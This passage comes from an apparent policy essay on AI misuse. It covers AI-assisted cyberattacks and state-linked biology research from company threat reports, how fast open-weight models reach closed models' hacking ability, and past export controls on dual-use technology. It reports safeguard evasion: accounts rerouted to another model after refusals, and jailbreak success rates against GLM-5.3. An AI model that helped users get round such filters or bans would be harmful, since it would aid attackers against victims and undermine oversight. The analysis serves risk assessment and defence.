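The speed of attacks is easier to document. In one breach, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that reviews alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent this.

More automation didn't always mean more damage, since people directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, so ordinary security measures would have helped many of the victims. However, the Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month.

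Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models, so these cases involved weaker models than the ones that did best in the tests of hacking ability. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, and all of them failed. The record of misuse may look worse once attackers can get models that strong, whether from a company or as open weights.

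Bans also have limited effect when attackers steal other people's access. For a month, the activist used only access stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with older tools and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. Each developer may then see a few requests that look harmless by themselves, which helps explain why no single company can describe a whole attack.

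Google has a wider view because its security researchers investigate attacks as well as misuse of its Gemini models. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them. The case is important even though the attack seems to have failed, because with earlier bug-finding tools, writing an exploit still mostly required an expert.

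Google's later reports describe the same general trend as Anthropic's. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google sells protection against such attacks, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the findings together with one of its products. This is a reason to be careful with Google's language, though the evidence for the trend is stronger because Anthropic, a competitor, also reports it.

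In July 2026, Microsoft researchers described a method of theft that Anthropic later linked to the suspected Russian spies. Their description supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins but doesn't establish how much of the work AI did.

Sources that look independent often rely on the same company reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, lists Anthropic's report and press coverage in its entry on the 2025 extortion campaign. Verizon's annual study of data breaches included some of the results from the 832 accounts. Counting these sources as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

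Police, insurers and the companies that clean up after attacks could provide better data, since they learn of attacks from the victims, whichever model the attacker used. But they would have trouble telling whether a person or an AI stole a database, because the theft looks much the same either way.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

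In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The proposed work, at a military institute, involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its operators had set it up to send requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators returned within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

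Another scientist spent weeks using Claude for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the scientist used only two of its weakest. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

The filter didn't stop the other three projects. For one, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed the proposal because it was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two scientists studied venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims, and the filter largely let them continue. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and it couldn't reliably classify research on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

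In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, after Claude had given the scientists a good deal of help. News reports that Anthropic "blocked" them therefore need some qualification.

Anthropic also couldn't establish what the research was for, and says it does not claim the scientists intended harm. Vicens and Baptista (2026) went further in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, writing that the company "broke up attempts to use its Claude models to develop biological weapons". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful about the chikungunya project. He told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

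### How outside experts read the cases

Two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the report as real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly seeking AI's help with pathogens.

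Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious when Gounder (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic report*. He pointed out that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and that armed forces also do medical research to protect their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the scientist's earlier publications, the institution's funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

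The scientists' secrecy is the most suspicious part of the story, but hiding their location does little to distinguish weapons scientists from any others. In a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, even someone doing harmless research has to hide their location to use it. Koblentz said secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their work. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

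Anthropic's figures support this more cautious interpretation. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company didn't say how many.

Anthropic counters that individual scientists may not know what their work is for. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist's sincerity therefore doesn't rule out weapons work, but the same argument could cast suspicion on almost any state laboratory. Weber's description of the scientists as weapons developers goes further than the published evidence supports.

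Weber's proposal to give only trusted researchers access to AI with advanced biological abilities is easier to defend, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the most capable tools. If a company can't tell from a conversation what someone intends, it can at least check who they are and where they work. But legitimate scientists in excluded countries lose access to tools they might have used against diseases that affect their own populations.

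Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but noted that it had done so voluntarily and that no US policy requires developers to test frontier models for biological risks. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, advised against either dismissing the findings or overreacting to them.

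### Where is the lone novice?

Unlike the untrained people in the laboratory trials, the five scientists had relevant training and at least some institutional support, and several had state funding. The bird flu researcher's group probably also had samples of the virus. All five used AI much as other scientists do, to save time on writing, analysis and planning.

For experts, the relevant uplift is how much faster or better they can work with AI, which researchers have barely measured. Using AI to draft a grant application in an hour saves effort, but a trained virologist could have written one anyway. The more worrying possibility is that stronger models will suggest ideas the scientist couldn't have come up with or solve problems they couldn't solve, but the published cases contain little evidence of that so far.

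Novices may have tried too, even though none appear in these five cases. Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations, and it may have had less reason to publish a crude request that its filter blocked immediately. It considers openly stated bad intentions a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. A novice could also use an open-weight model, where no company would notice.

The cases suggest that filters aimed at novices are too narrow. Governments that want to limit what state-backed scientists can do with AI will need to consider who has access to a model as well as which questions it refuses to answer.

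### Reasoning from a rare event

Biological attacks have been rare, and neither Aum Shinrikyo nor Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, was a lone novice. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others.

This history is reassuring, but it can't rule out a fairly high risk. Suppose that in 50 years no individual or group has killed more than 1,000 people in a biological attack. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in 50 years. Even at 6% a year, that chance would be about 5%.

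The record of past attacks is even less informative if AI changes what attackers can do. AI might make little difference if attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, but it could make a large difference if they have been rare mainly because the people who wanted to lacked the ability. Either explanation would fit the record. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is some evidence for lack of ability, since the group clearly had the motive.

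A few more years without an attack also wouldn't settle whether AI raises the risk of one. Suppose AI either leaves the annual risk at 0.5% or raises it to 5%, and someone considers the two equally likely. After three years without an attack, that person should still put the chance of the higher risk at about 47%. Governments that wait for the attack rate to change will probably find out only after an attack has happened.

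Cyberattacks are frequent enough that a change in their usual rate should show up fairly quickly, if investigators can work out when attackers used AI. But catastrophic cyberattacks are rare, and records of thousands of data thefts are little help in estimating how likely someone is to disable a country's electricity for weeks.

### The harm so far

None of the attacks in these company reports reached a catastrophic scale. Victims of the cyberattacks mainly lost data, money and privacy. Some losses were serious. The suspected Russian spies, for example, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Perhaps the closest any attack came to physical equipment was when criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

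The record of cyberattacks is strong evidence that AI already does much of the work in real break-ins and that small groups benefit from using it. But the record is too selective to show how much total harm AI has added.

The published record is much smaller for biology. It shows that scientists connected to states have evaded restrictions to use frontier models, and that some of their research could be dangerous if misused. Anthropic describes AI help with plans, data and documents, but reports no case of anyone releasing a pathogen or toxin.

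## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread

A company can hinder attackers by banning them and filtering its models' answers, but only while they need its models. Once someone else publishes an equally capable open-weight model, attackers can switch to that one. The lag before that happens largely determines how long defenders have to prepare. For hacking, open-weight models in 2026 were mostly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

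### How researchers calculate the lag

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, averaged over every day in the period.

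That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower, provided the difference could easily be due to chance. If the open model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months. Another way to estimate the lag is from the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so 8 points correspond to about seven months.

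Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every six months, and each one matches the closed models of four months earlier. The lag between open and closed models is four months on release day and ten months just before the next release, so it averages seven. Defenders should plan for four months, because that is how long they have before attackers can download the capability.

General tests may also make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to do well on a public test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones.

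The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model from a Beijing company in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The second test measures a somewhat different skill, but that probably doesn't fully explain the wider gap.

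### The lag for hacking

Government testers usually estimate how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the closed model whose results it matches. The table combines CAISI's results with those from two AISI publications, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
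|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
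| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | AISI, newer simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

For GLM-5.2, the lag was shorter on hacking than on general ability. The same seems true of DeepSeek's model, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier overall. A government that relied on the general figure would have overestimated how much time it had.

In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence came within weeks from Kimi K3, a model by Moonshot AI, another Beijing company. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, about as many as Opus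 4.6 from five months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that it didn't gain full control with any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found mixed results. Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks, which GLM-5.2 mostly couldn't do, but it solved none of the company's hardest challenges.

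Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent scores are roughly consistent with their conclusion. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and behind Mythos Preview (165). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

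Barry used these scores to calculate the lag reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. He counted back from mid-October, but CAISI had already tested GLM-5.3 by 17 September. The lag was therefore at least a month shorter on the day attackers could first download the model, which fits AISI's range.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched a stronger closed model, Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be chance, and these networks had no human defenders either. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed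 models in 2027.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are catching up in ability. AISI put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025, when the length of task that the best models could handle was doubling about every eight months. With a lag of eight months, the best closed models could handle tasks twice as long as the best open ones. By early 2026 the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models with a lead of five and a half months would handle tasks about 2.25 times as long, so the difference in ability grew slightly even though the lag got shorter.

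### The lag for biology

The government measurements cover hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. General science tests are little help because the scores are too close together to convert into a lag in months. On one set of graduate-level questions, for example, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8.

The lag may be short for biological knowledge, because much of it is in published papers that any developer can use for training. Practical help could take longer to spread, because it requires a model to work out what went wrong from a vague description or a photograph. One of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tested whether models could reason about photographs of people's half-built IKEA furniture, and open models were about seven months behind. That skill is related to troubleshooting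 cell cultures, but a furniture test is a poor substitute for testing it directly.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores higher on Epoch AI's general index than both o3 and Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all virologists, and Opus 4's biological abilities led Anthropic to add special protections. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, anyone can now download a model with the abilities those protections were meant to control. This is a rough estimate that could be wrong by many months in either direction. Testing open models on the same biology questions would be an inexpensive way to check it.

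### From the data centre to a gaming computer

Open weights are useful to an attacker only if the attacker can afford to run them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. AISI's hacking tests included an even steeper fall. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

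Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42, which most criminals can already afford. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same attack would cost between $4 and $8 a year later.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a home computer with a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models available six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

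The best open-weight models are far too big for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (its numerical weights), according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they would fill more than 40 of the 32-gigabyte cards that Epoch AI considered. Most users must therefore rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them. This gives investigators some chance of tracing an attacker, because a cloud company can keep records and check its customers' identities. Investigators will mostly lose that chance once an equally capable model fits on a gaming card.

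### How capabilities spread

Rising efficiency makes the other routes easier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They range from a halving every eight months to a fourfold reduction each year. At a threefold reduction each year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take about 370 chips three years later.

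Other developers can use these savings to build a similar model independently. Epoch AI found that US companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had been between four and 14 months behind, with an average of seven. A Chinese company's catching up doesn't by itself give criminals unrestricted access, because the company can release a model without publishing its weights, just as an American one can. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in October and published the weights in November. Publishing them later would have given defenders more time.

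Licences do much less to limit misuse. Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but that condition doesn't apply to people who use the model internally, and a criminal would ignore it anyway.

Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once without repeating the training, perhaps before its developer has released it. An average lag calculated from past releases doesn't account for theft.

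Distillation is slower, and how much it contributes is disputed. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The practice is common and isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

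The hacking results fit the second view somewhat better. A company can distil only from answers it can obtain. Mythos Preview was never public, and in tests OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 from writing exploits. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to both models within about half a year. Z.ai could have learned general programming from American models and developed the hacking ability itself, or someone could have bypassed the restrictions.

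The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. This is plausible, because filtered answers would contain few working exploits for a model to learn from. If so, the filters that stop a closed model's users from misusing it also keep some dangerous abilities out of the models that others train on its answers.

### What developers of open models can still do

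Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard is often weak, and users can remove it from open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop exploits in ten realistic tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

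Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data may be a more durable approach. A model that never learned something can't reveal it, even if a user removes its refusals. But a determined user could train the model further or give it the missing documents to read. Filtering should therefore work best against people who couldn't find or recognise the right documents themselves, including many of the novices that governments worry about. It is less promising against hacking, because the necessary knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming that removing it would ruin the model for most customers.

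Developers can also try to train a model so that later changes don't easily restore a dangerous ability. This is difficult because they have to anticipate future attempts to undo the training. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Testing is more useful before release, while the developer can still change its plans. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot published them anyway. With so little time, the assessment mainly helped defenders know what to expect. An earlier test could give a willing developer time to remove an ability or postpone publication.

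US policy has left this decision to companies. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This looks backwards, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open one.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are fair, but they apply to different organisations,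 since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and few hospitals do.

### How much time a restriction can buy

Based on the 2026 figures, one company restricting its own model gives defenders four to seven months to prepare against hacking. This estimate already includes the effect of current restrictions, such as filters and limited releases, so adding more months for them would count them twice.

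In the earlier software example, defenders had three months' warning and needed ten months to finish their repairs. They would finish just in time if the lag were seven months, but three months late if it were four. In the second case, the company that built the first model could not help by keeping that model private for longer.

To gain more time, governments would have to persuade the developers of open models to wait, including those in China. Better protection against theft and distillation could also help, and so could limits on chip exports. The lag would shrink if efficiency improved faster or if someone found a way to make existing open models much better at hacking. There would be no lag for a model that was at the frontier when its developer published the weights.

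The end of the lag hasn't led to immediate disaster so far. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who sees benefits in open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

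Lambert usefully distinguishes strained security teams from public infrastructure that stops working, and the evidence he cites mostly concerns the strained teams. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build a model into their operations, and defenders may find and announce many flaws before anyone exploits them.

Some of the new danger comes from the delay between when software makers publish security fixes and when users receive them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox's users hadn't received them yet. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce that risk by shortening the delay, without any restriction on AI.

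## What happened when governments restricted dual-use technology

A company can withhold a capability only until its rivals copy it, but a government might delay its spread for longer by restricting all of them at once. Government restrictions on other dual-use technologies have ranged from decades of partial success to almost immediate failure. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the technology required a scarce physical input, how many actors had to comply, and how much legitimate use the restriction prevented.

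| Restriction | Physical bottleneck | Who had to comply | Legitimate use lost | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Enriched uranium and plutonium | About 190 states | Little, since reactors can run on imported fuel | Since 1970, with some failures |
| US encryption controls | None | Anyone with a copy of the software | Secure products for foreign customers | Until 2000 in law, but hardly at all in practice |
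| Controls on intrusion software | None | 41 states and their security companies | Some cross-border work on software flaws | Four years before members rewrote them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None that is easy to inspect | More than 180 states | Almost none | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Chip export controls | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | A few companies and governments | Chinese research and American sales | Since 2022, with smuggling and repeated changes |

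### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, which is the fact most relevant to misuse. This history is the best evidence that blocking the spread of a technology can work for decades.

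Restricting nuclear weapons technology worked largely because producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large industrial effort that is hard to hide. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. In return, they can have nuclear power. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run ordinary reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries, so the treaty hinders civilian users fairly little.

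Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have led to military action, and inspectors have missed things. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The US government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with false claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed uranium enrichment sites in Iran.

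*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, citing the four countries that have acquired the bomb since the first five. But three of the four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never signed it, and Israel probably had a bomb before it took effect. The article argues more convincingly that American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since most US allies felt safe enough without their own. The treaty and American power probably both mattered. The role of American protection makes the nuclear record harder to apply to AI misuse, because a government can offer an ally protection in return for restraint but has nothing similar to offer a ransomware gang.

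AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI fails for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as uranium. Even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The first two reasons are convincing. Klyman and Piliero add that no particular ability distinguishes harmful AI systems from peaceful ones, whereas uranium for bombs can be identified by its level of enrichment. They also note that private companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. The third reason is weaker for misuse, because an old model stays dangerous until its targets repair their systems.

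### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Officials restricted exports so that intelligence agencies could keep reading the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals.

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann over the program's export for three years before dropping the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program legally.

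Large companies had to obey the rules, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. Many Americans ended up using it too. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers to find the right key among about 1.1 trillion possibilities in eight days. So the controls mostly weakened the protection of ordinary customers, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download it.

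By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The following January, the US government gave in and let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys allowed under the old export rules, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

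This is a discouraging precedent for controls on AI software, and critics have cited it as one. After the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus noted that earlier limits on software exports, including limits on encryption, had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The precedent of PGP, the encryption software, applies much better to open-weight models than to closed ones, because a developer can switch off a closed model but nobody could recall copies of PGP. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread did a lot of good, whereas a model that writes exploits is more useful to attackers than PGP was.

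### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its 41 members added controls on intrusion software, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

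The rules on sharing knowledge caused most of the trouble. Someone who finds a software flaw often has to show the software's maker, who may be in another country, exactly how an attacker could exploit it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Security companies feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw or to help a foreign customer during an attack. In Japan, which already had such controls, HP pulled out of a hacking contest that year because of the legal complications.

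The US government shelved its proposal and went back to the other members. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017, the members exempted information exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States put a revised version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

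There is little evidence that the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on spyware had much effect on attackers. Israel, home to some of the best-known spyware companies, isn't a member, although it applies the arrangement's control lists voluntarily. The controls also didn't address theft. In July 2015, someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and published its files, which included exploits for previously unknown flaws. Criminals were using some of the exploits within days.

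The revised rules suggest a way to limit the harm of similar controls on AI. Officials could exempt particular kinds of defensive work in advance, so that a researcher who reports a flaw doesn't have to guess whether doing so is legal. But negotiating such exemptions for software took four years, and an AI model goes out of date much sooner.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It restricts purposes rather than materials, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine but not to arm a missile. The convention therefore prevents hardly any legitimate research, but violations are very hard to detect because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may contain the same equipment and organisms.

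Klyman and Piliero note that no international agency carries out inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

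From 1995, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Both objections had some merit. Even frequent visits might not reveal what a scientist intends to do with a culture. Anthropic had the same difficulty judging intent in 2026 with the scientists it banned.

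The Biological Weapons Convention has probably still done some good. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists to work on them or to sell them. But relying on a similar promise about AI would be unwise, because outsiders would have little chance of noticing if a state agreed not to use models for weapons research and then broke the agreement.

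### Chip export controls

Of all the inputs to advanced AI, chips most resemble uranium. AI Frontiers describes a concentrated supply in which Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In October 2022, the US government used this concentration to restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, mainly to slow military uses.

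Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly slower chip that the rules allowed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one of its best-known models on 2,048 H800s. The US government banned that chip too, a year after the original rules, but smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China.

American policy has also changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that covered chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip than any the earlier rules had allowed.

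Officials aimed these controls at a rival state. The controls affect criminals only indirectly, because a criminal can rent a few chips or pay someone else to run a model. They reduce misuse only if they delay the Chinese companies that publish strong open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about five months to match Mythos 5 at hacking, and nobody can tell whether it would have done so sooner without the controls.

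AI Frontiers argues that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and that their value depends on how the country uses that time. This is close to Toner's argument for guiding diffusion. It also suggests that a fair test of chip controls is whether defenders have made good use of any extra months.

### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order aimed to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

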